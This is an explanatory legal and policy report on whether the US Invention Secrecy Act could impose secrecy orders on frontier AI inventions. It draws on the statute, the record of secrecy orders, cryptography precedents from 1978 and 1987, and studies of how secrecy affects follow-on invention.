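# Could the Invention Secrecy Act be used to impose secrecy on frontier AI inventions?

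## How a secrecy order works and how many are in force

The US government could use the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 to impose secrecy on a frontier AI invention, but only if someone has disclosed that invention in a patent application. The Act lets certain departments and agencies, known as defense agencies, inspect patent applications. If one of them concludes that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, which forbids the applicant to reveal the invention and withholds the patent. The statute has no exception for software or AI. However, the Commissioner cannot act if an inventor never applies for a patent, and this probably limits the Act's use against AI more than anything in its wording. Whether an order on AI research would survive a First Amendment challenge is unsettled. Little published work applies the Act to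 frontier AI, so most of the answer has to come from the statute, the record of its use and legal writing on related questions.

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the working model. Without applying for a patent, a developer can keep its weights and methods as trade secrets, which are valuable information that the law protects because its owner keeps it confidential.

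### The patent bargain and its wartime exception

To get a patent, inventors "publicly disclose their inventions in exchange for a limited monopoly" (Keller, 2026, *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*). An applicant must describe the invention well enough for a person with ordinary skill in the field to make and use it. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) normally publishes the application 18 months after the earliest filing date, under rules set out in its *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing*.

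A military might object to publishing a patent application because it can reveal how to make something that is hard to copy from the product alone. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, describes a wartime copper-based paint that let Navy ships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed. In 1950 the Navy's patent counsel testified that he could give anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to work out the recipe in any reasonable time. He thought a patent application for it would deserve a secrecy order, because an application "is a book which tells the complete story".

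Congress first made an exception to the bargain in October 1917. In wartime, the Commissioner could order an invention kept secret if publishing it might help the enemy, and could withhold the patent until the war ended. In July 1940, before the United States entered the Second World War, Congress dropped the wartime requirement. A 1942 law extended the power for the rest of the war. These measures were temporary, and by 1951 the peace treaty with Japan was about to end them, along with the orders then in force. Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act to preserve the power, and in 1952 it moved the provisions into sections 181 to 188 of title 35 of the U.S. Code, where they remain.

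Three decades after the 1951 Act, the House committee complained that Congress had never worked out why invention secrecy should exist in peacetime. The Act let orders run for as long as a presidentially declared emergency lasted, plus six months. President Truman had declared an emergency in December 1950, and its effect on secrecy orders lasted until March 1979, so the agencies did not have to reconsider any order for 27 years.

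### Two routes to an order

Section 181 (*Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*) sets out one procedure for imposing secrecy on inventions in which the government has a property interest and another for inventions in which it has none.

If the government has a property interest in an invention, the head of the agency holding that interest judges whether disclosure "might ... be detrimental to the national security". If the agency notifies the Commissioner that it might, the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order.

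For a private invention, the Commissioner first decides whether disclosure "might" be detrimental to national security. If so, the Commissioner opens the application to the defense agencies. The statute names the Secretary of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission (the Department of Energy now sponsors orders in the commission's field) and lets the President designate others, which have included the Department of Homeland Security since 2003. Everyone who reads the application signs a dated acknowledgment. If the head of a defense agency then concludes, under a stricter standard, that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner must order the invention kept secret.

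A small group at the patent office does the first screening by comparing new applications, including provisional ones, with lists of sensitive subjects (Nestor, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, 2026). The government has released the 1971 list, which included inflatable boats and solar photovoltaic generators as well as chemical weapons, but has blacked out almost all of the later versions it has released. During a review, the office will not publish the application until at least six months after filing or three months after referral to an agency, whichever is later. Under its regulations, the office does not refer inventions made outside the United States to the defense agencies.

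The difference between "might" and "would" gives a private inventor less protection than it seems to. The House committee called the standard "subjective and absolute" because neither the patent office nor any higher authority reviewed how an agency head formed the opinion, and the defense agencies had delegated that judgment to officials far down the ranks. The committee also found the boundary between the two routes unclear. Nobody had settled whether a nonexclusive right that the government acquires under a contract counts as a property interest. An Atomic Energy Commission lawyer had raised that question with Congress in 1951.

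An order lasts at most a year, but the Commissioner must renew it for another year each time the sponsoring agency affirms that the national interest still requires secrecy. The statute sets no limit on the number of renewals. In wartime, an order stays in effect until one year after hostilities end. The rule for declared emergencies, which kept the Truman-era orders in effect, still applies. The Commissioner may lift an order only when the sponsoring agency gives notice that disclosure would no longer do harm.

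### What an order forbids

A secrecy order applies to the invention itself, not just the patent application. According to USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, a section of the manual that patent examiners follow, it "restricts disclosure or publication of the invention in any form". The owner may not tell anyone who did not already know about the invention, including its own employees, unless the order allows it. The order also covers any other application that contains a significant part of the same subject matter. The patent office told the House committee that an order remains in effect even after the applicant abandons the application.

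If a US citizen in the country already knows about the invention, the owner must warn them that an order exists. If the person is a foreign national or is abroad, the owner must not mention the order and must instead report the person's name and address to the patent office.

USPTO continues to examine applications that are under a secrecy order. Under its *Examination of Secrecy Order Cases*, examiners with security clearances work on them in a secure location, and if they find the invention patentable, the office holds the application while the order is in force. An agency can ask the Commissioner to seal an application even from cleared examiners. The Defense Department had two applications under seal in 1980.

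How much an order hurts depends on its type, of which there are three.

- **Type I** is for unclassified technical data with a military or space use. It works much like an export control (a rule that requires a license to send listed goods or data to foreign countries or persons). The owner can go on using the invention in business at home, and can seek patents in 18 countries that have reciprocal security agreements with the United States.
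- **Type II** is for material that is classified, or that qualifies for classification, where the owner has a security agreement with the Defense Department. The owner must handle the invention as classified information, which the executive branch has formally marked as secret for national security.
- **Type III**, the general order, covers the rest, including material that could be classified but whose owner has no security agreement. It bars disclosure to anyone without the Commissioner's written consent, although it often comes with a permit that loosens this.

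A company without a Defense Department security agreement could therefore receive the broadest prohibition, and it would have no existing arrangement for sharing the material with cleared people.

### Permits, appeals and penalties

Someone under a secrecy order can petition for a permit to disclose the invention to particular people, or for a modification of the order, for instance to file abroad. The petition must give the reason for the disclosure, and a request to file abroad must list the countries and everyone who will handle the papers. Firms that routinely need to share restricted material can apply for a general permit. The patent office passes these petitions to the sponsoring agency, which decides them (USPTO, *Secrecy and License to Export*, 2026).

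The owner can also petition to have the order rescinded, most plausibly by showing that the information is already public and the order is futile. Sometimes the agency will agree to lift the order if the applicant removes the sensitive part and what remains still explains how to make the invention. If the petition fails, the owner has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the patent office. The House committee had doubts about this sequence because Congress had deleted a requirement to protest to the agency first from the 1951 bill, and the patent office had put one back by regulation.

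If someone violates a secrecy order, the Commissioner may treat the invention as abandoned from the time of the violation under section 182. The applicant then forfeits every claim against the United States based on the invention, including any claim for compensation. Section 186 adds criminal penalties. According to *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, a guide by the law firm Sierra IP Law, a person who knows of the order and willfully discloses the invention without authorization faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

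The Act also stops inventors from avoiding the screening by filing abroad first. Under section 184, anyone seeking a foreign patent on an invention made in the United States needs a foreign filing license. Filing at the US patent office counts as a request for one, and after six months an applicant who has received no secrecy order has an implied license. Section 185 bars people who file abroad without permission from getting a US patent, though the office can grant a retroactive license for an honest mistake. Violating section 184 can bring the same criminal penalties as breaching a secrecy order. These rules concern patent filings and do not oblige anyone to seek a patent.

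### Compensation

Section 183 gives the applicant a right to compensation for damage the order causes and for the government's use of the invention. This was more generous than the 1917 law, under which inventors first had to offer their invention to the government and could recover only if the government used it. The right starts when the patent office reports that it would grant the patent but for the order, and ends six years after a patent issues. The applicant claims compensation from the agency that requested the order. If the two sides cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers just, and the applicant can sue for the balance in the Court of Federal Claims or a federal district court.

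The House committee judged this right to compensation "more illusory than real". Witnesses testified that the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand secrecy orders the military's patent board had requested. The department had denied ten and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. The largest payments went to big companies that were willing to wait. International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million in 1961, plus yearly license fees, for a radar invention that had been under a secrecy order from 1941 to 1945. Much of that money was for the government's use of the invention rather than for the secrecy.

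Inventors who have sold nothing have difficulty proving damages, because a secrecy order prevents them from finding the customers and investors whose interest would show what the invention was worth. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), the Court of Claims accepted that lost financing and blocked demonstrations could support a claim, but after a trial the inventor recovered nothing because the evidence of damages was speculative. Some inventors do recover small sums. In 2015, the Air Force paid two inventors named Damnjanovic $63,000 to settle their suit.

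### The number of orders

At the end of fiscal year 2024, on September 30, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office data in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. In a recorded talk, *Your patent sucks* (2026), the patent attorney Steve Hansen gives a figure of 6,543 for fiscal 2025, including 18 new private-inventor orders. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an unsigned web page evidently updated since its stated date, reports that the government imposed 102 orders and rescinded 30 in fiscal 2025. The page is a weak source, but its numbers exactly match the increase of 72 orders between the other two sources.

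| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New orders | Rescinded | New private-inventor orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The total grows because agencies seldom give up existing orders. Between 2020 and 2024 they obtained 674 new orders and gave up 81. More orders are now in force than at the end of 1958, when there were 6,149 according to the House committee's figures, and far more than in 1980, when there were roughly 3,500.

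A private-inventor order, or "John Doe" order, covers an invention in which the government has no property interest. The cryptography orders of 1978 are the best-known examples of orders that reached researchers outside government. Private-inventor orders averaged about 15 a year from 2020 to 2024, ranging from 0 to 29. Earlier counts were higher, with 39 in fiscal 2017, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017), and 43 the year after. The jump to 356 new orders of all kinds in 2024 came mostly from the Navy and the Air Force, with 168 and 113, and Type II orders on classified material rose from 8 to 94. None of the 356 is listed as a private-inventor order. This is a little odd given the 102 general orders from the Defense Department that year, and it may partly reflect how the office sorted its cases.

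Published rates differ because some cover all secrecy orders and others cover only private-inventor orders. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a rate for all orders of about 50 per 600,000 applications a year, or 0.008 percent, which fits 2020 and 2021 but not the years since. Squires (2026), testifying to Congress for the patent office, put new filings in fiscal 2025 at about 475,233, up 2 percent from the year before. At those filing levels, roughly one application in 1,300 drew an order in 2024 and one in 4,700 in 2025. Nestor's rate of 0.003 percent is for private-inventor orders alone and matches 15 orders in 475,000 applications.

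These averages cover every field of invention, from household goods to radar, so they are a poor guide to the odds for an application on frontier AI. The current screening criteria would be a better guide, but the government has not released them, as the Federation of American Scientists noted when it published the 2018 figures.

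## Which frontier AI inventions an order could reach

The government can put a secrecy order on a frontier AI invention only if someone has disclosed the invention in a patent application and an agency judges that publishing it would be "detrimental to the national security". The national security test is loose, and much frontier AI research could probably meet it, but inventors decide whether to apply for a patent.

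### What filing sets off

Section 181, in the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, addresses harm from publishing a patent application or granting a patent. For a private invention, the procedure starts when the Commissioner lets the defense agencies inspect "the application for patent in which such invention is disclosed." The forfeiture rule in section 182 likewise applies only to inventions disclosed in an application.

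Unlike the Atomic Energy Act, the Invention Secrecy Act does not require inventors to report their inventions to the government. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who makes an invention useful in producing atomic energy or special nuclear material, such as plutonium, must report it to the Department of Energy within 180 days unless they have described it in a patent application, according to *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* (1991).

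A secrecy order covers more than the application. Section 186 makes it a crime to disclose "the invention, or material information with respect thereto", and the USPTO's manual extends this prohibition to unpublished details. For an AI method, the prohibition plausibly covers a draft paper, the training code and the experimental logs, even if the applicant filed none of them. No court appears to have ruled on how broadly it applies to software.

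In the patent office's view, a lab that regretted filing could not escape a secrecy order by abandoning its application. Sidney Diamond, then the Commissioner, told the House Committee on Government Operations that abandoning an application does not necessarily mean abandoning the invention, because some applicants carry the same material into a later filing. The committee found this reasonable for continuing applications, but not where the applicant had really given up. It also noted that the defense agencies took the opposite position on compensation, arguing that an invention had no recognizable value until the office found it patentable.

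The law is less clear for a lab that wants to patent only abroad. The lab still needs a foreign filing license, and if it has no US application on file, it must send the patent office a copy of the material. USPTO's rules allow for the possibility that defense agencies will have to inspect such material under section 181. However, that section refers only to applications for patent, and here there is no US application for the Commissioner to withhold. The office can stop the foreign filing by refusing the license. It is unclear whether it can also issue a secrecy order, though the wording of section 181 suggests it cannot. What appears to be a patent office FAQ, reposted by USPTO.report, describes a fairly simple system in which the office numbers, processes and stores each petition. If the lab later files in the United States, the screener cannot tell that it petitioned earlier.

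### A training method that halves computing cost

Suppose a lab finds a training method that halves the computing cost of a frontier model. Under the text of section 181, no secrecy order can reach the method if the lab keeps it as a trade secret. The lab then gives up the chance of a patent and risks someone else finding the method or leaking it.

If the lab files, the patent office screens the application, and a defense agency that sees it can require an order. Until an order arrives, the lab is free to publish, as the House committee noted, and in January 1980 the office had a backlog of 64 working days for security screening alone. After an order, the lab could probably keep using the method in its own training runs. This is an inference from the statute's text, which penalizes disclosing an invention or filing it abroad, but not using it. Under a general (Type III) order, the lab would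 need permission to explain the method to engineers who did not already know it.

A lab might instead publish a paper first and still file in the United States, where inventors have a year to apply after disclosing their own inventions. Once the paper is out, an order could achieve little, as the director of the National Security Agency conceded about one cryptography order, and the lab could petition to have it rescinded as futile. An order might still cover details that are in the application but not the paper, though this is also an inference.

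Nestor argues that this grace period weakens the Invention Secrecy Act, and that the America Invents Act weakened it further when it moved the United States from a first-to-invent to a first-to-file system in 2013. Inventors can now use or sell an invention abroad during the year before filing without losing their US rights. An inventor who publishes early can also stop a rival's later disclosure from counting against the application, which may tempt some to publish before they file.

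Nestor's argument is stronger about the grace period than about the 2013 changes. As Nestor notes, the earlier law already gave inventors a year to file after publishing, so an AI lab that posts its papers online could have done much the same before. China and some European countries have stricter grace periods, so a lab that wants patents there has good reason to file before publishing. Nestor accepts this but answers that a preventive law should not rely on inventors behaving ideally. One possible remedy is removing the grace period only for inventions that end up under secrecy orders. Nestor thinks this would not be even remotely fair unless the government told inventors more about which subjects it screens for.

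Suppose the lab is under an order and wants to sell access to a model trained with the method. USPTO's *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991) describes Type I orders as allowing production and sale at home and abroad if all parties know about the order and the seller has any export license it needs. Even under a Type III order, selling access probably discloses nothing the order covers, because customers see the model's answers but not how the lab trained it.

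Releasing the weights is riskier, because a skilled engineer might be able to work back from them to the invention. The Navy's lawyer thought nobody could do this with a barrel of antifouling paint, but the House committee also described radar-absorbing tiles that the Conductron Corporation made for the F-111 aircraft. The tiles themselves were classified, apparently because laboratory analysis could have revealed how they responded to radar. By June 1970 the company had 27,000 pounds of secret scrap waiting to be destroyed. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, but the secrecy order on the patent application lasted until February 1975.

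Releasing a model's weights could disclose some inventions but not others, though this and the rest of the paragraph are inference. If the invention is a way of sequencing the training data, the finished weights may show little trace of it. If it is a new model architecture, releasing the weights in usable form would disclose it, because anyone who runs the model needs to know the design. A public release would also make it hard to meet the conditions of a Type I secrecy order, since the lab could not notify everyone who downloaded the file.

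Finally, a rival may find the same method independently. Under USPTO's regulations, the rival's US application falls within the existing order if it contains "any significant part" of the same subject matter. If the rival never files, the order probably does not bind it, because section 182 applies to the inventor and people with a legal connection to the inventor, and section 186 punishes only those who know of the order. It is less clear whether the order would bind a rival that learned of it, because section 186 begins with "whoever" and is not limited to the applicant. If the rival published the method, the first lab could cite the publication in a petition to lift its own order, but it would have to stay silent about the method until the agency agreed.

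An order is even less likely to reach a foreign rival's inventions, because the patent office does not send inventions made abroad for review. According to *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office*, the office assumed in 1991 that an invention was foreign only if all its inventors were foreign, so one American on the team could be enough for the invention to be sent for review.

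### What AI labs choose to patent

In May 2017, Google applied for a patent on the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. Its researchers posted the paper that introduced the design a few weeks later. The application gave the government a chance to impose secrecy on the invention under the Act, but the government did not do so, and the patent issued in 2019.

Labs have since become more secretive about their main models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI does hold patents, including some on generating computer code from plain-language descriptions, but customers can see that kind of feature. A cheaper training method is easier to hide, so a lab has less to gain from patenting it. A lab would also have difficulty proving that a competitor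 was using the method inside the competitor's data centers. For both reasons, the method in the example is probably among the inventions least likely to reach the patent office.

Public patent counts are a poor guide to what a lab has filed. Most applications stay confidential for 18 months, and the patent office does not normally publish provisional ones. An applicant who is not filing abroad can ask the office not to publish an application before it grants a patent. The counts also exclude applications under secrecy orders.

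Secrecy orders could also miss inventions made by AI. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court for patent cases held that an inventor must be a human being. If an AI system devises a training method and no person contributes enough to count as an inventor, the lab cannot get a valid patent on it and has one more reason to keep it secret. If the lab filed anyway, it could still receive an order. Diamond told the House committee that, as he understood it, agencies ask for orders because of what an application discloses, whether or not the invention is patentable. But the lab would probably have no claim to compensation, because that right begins only when the patent office reports that it would otherwise grant a patent.

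### Work under government contract

If the government has a property interest in an AI invention, the lower "might" standard applies, and the statute lets only the agency with that interest request an order. The House committee complained that the patent office had blurred this rule by circulating applications in which a civilian agency, such as the National Science Foundation, held the interest.

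An order is close to automatic for classified work. Agencies can classify an invention whether or not anyone has applied for a patent, according to IPWatchdog's *Export Control Issues in U.S. Patent Prosecution* (2024). If an application has classification markings, USPTO requires the applicant to get a secrecy order, have the material declassified or show a good-faith effort to obtain an order. Otherwise the applicant loses the application. Around 1980, the office issued about 300 orders a year, and 240 to 270 of them were for applications that already had such markings. An AI lab doing classified work for the military is therefore much more likely to receive an order than one developing a commercial chatbot.

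It is less clear which standard applies to a commercial method developed partly with government money. The committee report on the Act described a property interest as including less than full ownership, for example where the inventor keeps the foreign rights. Whether a nonexclusive license is also enough was unsettled as of 1980. If it is, a lab that granted the government such a license under a research contract could face an order under the lower standard.

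### What counts as detrimental

The House committee considered the "would be detrimental" test for private inventions less demonstrable than the standard then used for classifying documents, which was whether disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to cause damage. It also gave an example of how much opinions can shift. Thirty years after a Navy lawyer argued for secrecy over antifouling paint, the Navy had developed another such paint, held three patents on compounds of that kind, none under a secrecy order, and was licensing them to 24 businesses.

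The patent office's screeners mainly use the Patent Security Category Review List, which the military's patent board prepares. The January 1971 edition covered 21 groups of technology in 24 pages. It was still current twenty years later, with only five pages of revisions, according to *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office*. Screeners also used the Militarily Critical Technologies List, whose secret version was about 500 pages long.

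The 1971 list mostly covers things an army might use or face, but it has at least one very broad entry, for a "weapons system using any component or components" that would produce a unique result. In the May 2009 version, the government released the names of the broad groups, such as vehicles and power supply, and blacked out everything beneath them. Nestor found that these groups match the 1971 ones exactly, but a subject such as machine learning could be listed under any of them without outsiders knowing. Nestor compares the list with a British one from 2008, which the UK government released with few redactions, and doubts that the US needs to keep its list secret.

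An invention could receive a secrecy order even if it were not on the list. Under the statute, the decision depends on the Commissioner's opinion and then the agency's, and USPTO tells all its examiners to watch for sensitive material that the screeners missed. Nestor notes that federal agencies' published examples of national security threats already include AI. USPTO has also used the export control lists in screening, so a referral becomes more likely if the government adds an AI technology to those lists.

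Most referrals probably do not lead to a secrecy order. In fiscal 1979 the office received 107,409 applications and showed 4,829 of them to the defense agencies, according to testimony to the House committee. The agencies obtained 243 orders. Only 43 of those, or about one for every 2,500 applications received, were for applications that had arrived without classification markings. These figures are old and cover every technology, not just AI.

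No publicly known order concerns an AI invention. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the patent office reports how many orders each agency sponsors but not their subjects. Outsiders mostly learn an order's subject after the government lifts it and a patent issues, which is rare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* lists six such patents for fiscal 2014 and three for 2015. An order imposed on an AI method in the past few years could easily still be secret.

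### Economic harm

Halving the cost of training is mainly a commercial advantage, and the Act does not mention economic harm. In April 2012, at Congress's request, the patent office asked whether the Act should. USPTO's *Notice of Request for Comments* (2012) also asked whether the existing national security criteria needed review. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2012) counted thirteen questions on economic security and three on national security, and said the aim was to protect economically significant patents "from discovery by foreign entities".

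Groups representing research universities opposed the idea, according to Research Professional News' *University groups oppose PTO proposal* (2012). Steven Aftergood, who ran the secrecy project at the Federation of American Scientists, also objected, writing in its *Patent Office Weighs Patent Secrecy for "Economic Security"* that economic security could conceivably involve every new invention. Applicants could already ask the Patent Office not to publish their applications before granting a patent, and Aftergood thought an inventor was likely to judge an invention's economic importance better than any third party.

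The proposal did not become law. The U.S. Code lists no amendment to section 181 after 1999, and the section still refers only to national security. An agency that wanted to suppress a cheaper training method would therefore need a security reason, though it would not have to prove that reason to the patent office. The reason might be that the method would help a hostile military train stronger models on the chips it already has.

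## Secrecy orders on cryptography and their effect on later invention

The closest precedent for a secrecy order on AI research is the use of such orders on cryptography, where academics and private inventors also devised algorithms that a defense agency wanted to keep from foreign states. The three best-known cryptography orders each lasted less than six months, and at least two covered material that was already public.

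### The 1978 orders

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device to protect computers from intruders, with help from a National Science Foundation grant. A foundation affiliated with the university applied for a patent in October 1977. On April 21, 1978, Davida received a secrecy order requested by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. In testimony reprinted by the House Committee on Government Operations, a university official said the order did not explain why the device was a threat, how long the secrecy would last or how to appeal.

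Davida had trouble seeing how to comply, because the department's secretary might already have sent the technical report to anyone who asked for it, and some of the material was in a grant proposal. He also had to name people who had received the report, which would have involved colleagues. The university's chancellor protested, and newspapers across the country covered the story. On June 15, a one-paragraph notice lifted the order.

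Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in the open literature. A middle manager had made the decision, and no one more senior had checked it. Inman set up a higher-level committee to review such requests, and it found the order unwarranted. But he rejected the charge that the agency had interfered with academic freedom. If Davida had chosen to publish in a journal, Inman said, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order".

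The same would be true of an AI researcher who posts a paper or code without filing. Publishing still raised legal concerns, though. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that presenting cryptography papers at its symposium might break the arms export laws. The agency said the employee had acted alone. The society went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982).

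Around the time Davida's order arrived, the NSA obtained another on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller had applied for the patent on October 20, 1977. According to the agency's own account, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the research and communications security directorates both opposed classifying the device. It used spread spectrum, which spreads a signal over many frequencies, and one official argued that so many unclassified systems already used the technique that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations directorate wanted an order anyway. Inman, who this time made the decision personally, chose to "err on the side of national security".

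Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of planning to limit Americans' privacy, and the patent office lifted the order on October 11, 1978. The inventors got their patent in February 1980. Inman complained that their publicists had used the order to advertise the scrambler, arguing that it must be worth buying if the NSA wanted to restrict it.

Many AI inventions, like the scrambler, combine published techniques. If an agency resolves its doubts as Inman did, it could order secrecy for a training method that its own specialists think is too widely known to protect.

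### Voluntary review of papers

Inman thought the government had too little power over private cryptography, and said in a January 1979 speech that the Act offered only a "very limited possibility" of secrecy. The NSA wanted powers closer to those in the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts nuclear information whoever produces it. Diffie and Landau (2002) call the NSA's effort to get them "a dramatic failure".

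The agency got a voluntary system instead. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. Its members included Davida, the NSA's general counsel and representatives of scientific societies. The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. It recommended that authors send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA could then ask for changes, deletions or a delay. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member panel, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or comply with the result. Davida alone dissented, arguing that basic research was hard to separate from applications and that a voluntary system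 might lead to a compulsory one.

Wallerstein reported in 1982 that the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, both of which it resolved with the authors. *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (Landau, 1988) reports that researchers had submitted more than five hundred by January 1988. The agency would say only that it had requested changes in "a small number". At least one researcher withheld work at its request, but the agency could not stop someone else from releasing a paper. The 1989 news story *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* describes how a man named Gilmore released a paper by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle over Usenet, an early computer network. Merkle disagreed with the release.

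The government had more control over research it funded. In December 1980 the National Science Foundation gave the computer scientist Leonard Adleman a grant on the condition that the foundation could take up to 60 days to review potentially classifiable results before publication. MIT objected to the same wording in a grant to Ronald Rivest and negotiated a different version. Similar grant terms could apply to academic AI research even if no one files a patent application.

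Wallerstein doubted that voluntary review would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA, which reviewed the papers, used cryptography itself and could judge the work. AI researchers now post more papers on an ordinary day than cryptographers then published in a year. Even then, the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through because authors submitted to the journal and the agency at the same time. AI authors often post their work online before any journal sees it. Voluntary review would be more practical with a handful of frontier labs than with the whole field.

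### The zero-knowledge order of 1987

Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, devised a way for people to prove their identity, for instance with a smart card, without revealing the secret that proves it. Landau explains the method, which is short enough to describe here. Everyone shares a large number *n*, the product of two primes that nobody knows. A user picks several secret numbers and publishes the inverse of each one's square, modulo *n* and with a random sign. The exchange then has four steps:

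1. The user picks a new random number *r* and sends its square, again with a random sign.
2. The checker chooses some of the secrets at random.
3. The user replies with *r* multiplied by the chosen secrets.
4. The checker squares the reply and multiplies it by the published values for those secrets. The secrets cancel, which leaves the square of *r*, give or take the sign.

The random number hides the secrets from the checker and any eavesdropper, and working out those secrets from the published values is as hard as factoring *n*. If the exchange is repeated, an impostor is very unlikely to keep guessing correctly. The scheme was about a hundred times faster than earlier ones based on RSA, a widely used cipher.

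The three applied for a US patent on July 9, 1986. That summer they gave talks in Israel, Europe and the United States, including at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Berkeley and a large cryptography conference. They also submitted a paper to a computing conference to be held the following May. On January 6, 1987, three days before its six-month deadline to respond, the patent office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request. The inventors had to warn or report everyone they had told about the work. Shamir wrote to the computing conference's program committee about the duty to destroy copies of the paper and asked for advice.

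Committee members told colleagues, and several of them telephoned the NSA, as did a *New York Times* reporter. The government rescinded the order within two days, though Shamir received no official notice for another month and a half. The official reason was that the inventors were not US citizens. Defense Department spokesmen said the Army's reviewers would not have asked for the order if they had known this or that the work was already public. The application had reached them because it contained the phrase "potential military applications". The NSA declined to comment, but Shamir publicly thanked its staff for helping behind the scenes. Landau suggests that the agency wanted to stay on good terms with researchers who were voluntarily sending it their papers.

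For AI, the timing of the order may matter more than the mistake. The order took almost six months, and an AI team can release a paper and working code much sooner. If an order came after the release, the team would have to trace everyone who had seen the invention. Davida could not do this for a departmental report, and it would be hopeless for code that thousands of strangers had downloaded.

### Where the comparison with cryptography fails

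These orders were lifted partly because the inventors wanted attention and had allies. A large private lab might not want attention. If it had filed for a patent but otherwise meant to keep a method confidential, an order would harm it less than it harmed Davida, and few outsiders would know enough to protest. An order on a lab's method could therefore last much longer than the cryptography orders did.

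The cost of computing also changes who benefits from a disclosure. Davida told Congress that microprocessors made it possible to turn almost abstract ideas into machines overnight. By contrast, only those with a very large number of chips can use a better way to train a frontier model at full scale. Publishing it would help few people, but they would include the well-funded foreign developers that a defense agency would worry about most.

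Finally, Inman claimed that the government or its collaborators had already examined every idea from public cryptography, usually years earlier. If that was true, the NSA was well placed to judge what was dangerous. The government probably has no such lead in AI, so an agency reviewing a lab's application might have to rely on the lab to explain why the invention mattered.

### Two studies of later invention

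Three cases are too few to show how secrecy orders affect a field of research. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied the secrecy orders of the Second World War, when the patent office imposed about 11,200 of them on roughly one patent application in 25. Gross found 8,475 of these applications in archives, and 6,353 of those had become patents by 1979.

The office lifted almost all the orders on November 30, 1945, so inventions from early in the war generally stayed secret longest. Gross compared secret patents with others in the same technical class and filing year, and looked at how the difference in later citations changed with the filing date. Patents usually cite earlier ones for closely related work, so economists use citations to measure follow-on invention.

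Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940, relative to comparable patents. Gross found no such effect for the government's research contractors, who could ask permission to share their inventions. Most of the shortfall in citations was in patents filed three or four years after the secret ones. The shortfall then faded, which suggests that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on work but did not permanently keep inventors from building on the ideas.

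Firms that received many orders were also less likely to keep patenting in the affected fields, at least until 1960. This was clearest for small firms and those without government contracts. Gross could not be sure whether these firms invented less or just patented less, but thinks it more likely that they invented less, because large firms would have responded more if firms had only switched to trade secrets. Sales also suffered. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 product catalogs, compared with about 10 percent of new terms from patents that the government had not reviewed for secrecy.

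The orders seem to have kept the inventions secret. New words from the titles of secret patents became markedly more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the orders ended. But wartime classification was also in force and may explain part of this.

De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied secrecy orders under the 1951 Act. They identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under secrecy orders that were later lifted. Because nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, they examined the earlier patents that the secret ones had built on. They matched these with patents of the same class, age and citation record that ordinary, published patents had cited. Their main comparison used orders lasting more than three years and included 505 patents that secret patents had built on and 1,244 matched patents.

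While the order was in force, patents in the first group received 1.35 fewer citations each, a drop of about 41 percent relative to an average of 3.31. Total citations were still 45 percent lower five years after the secret patent was published, so the lost work had not reappeared. A statistical model better suited to counts gave a smaller drop of 29 percent during the order. Searching for patents with similar text, instead of counting citations, also showed a decline. In a check on these results, orders lasting less than a year, which would not have delayed publication, showed no effect.

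The decline also held among companies without Defense Department contracts, which makes it less likely that the decline only reflected defense firms hiding their inventions. But de Rassenfosse and colleagues could not observe inventions that nobody tried to patent, and their sample leaves out orders still in force. Many of the patents concerned radio, antennas and explosives.

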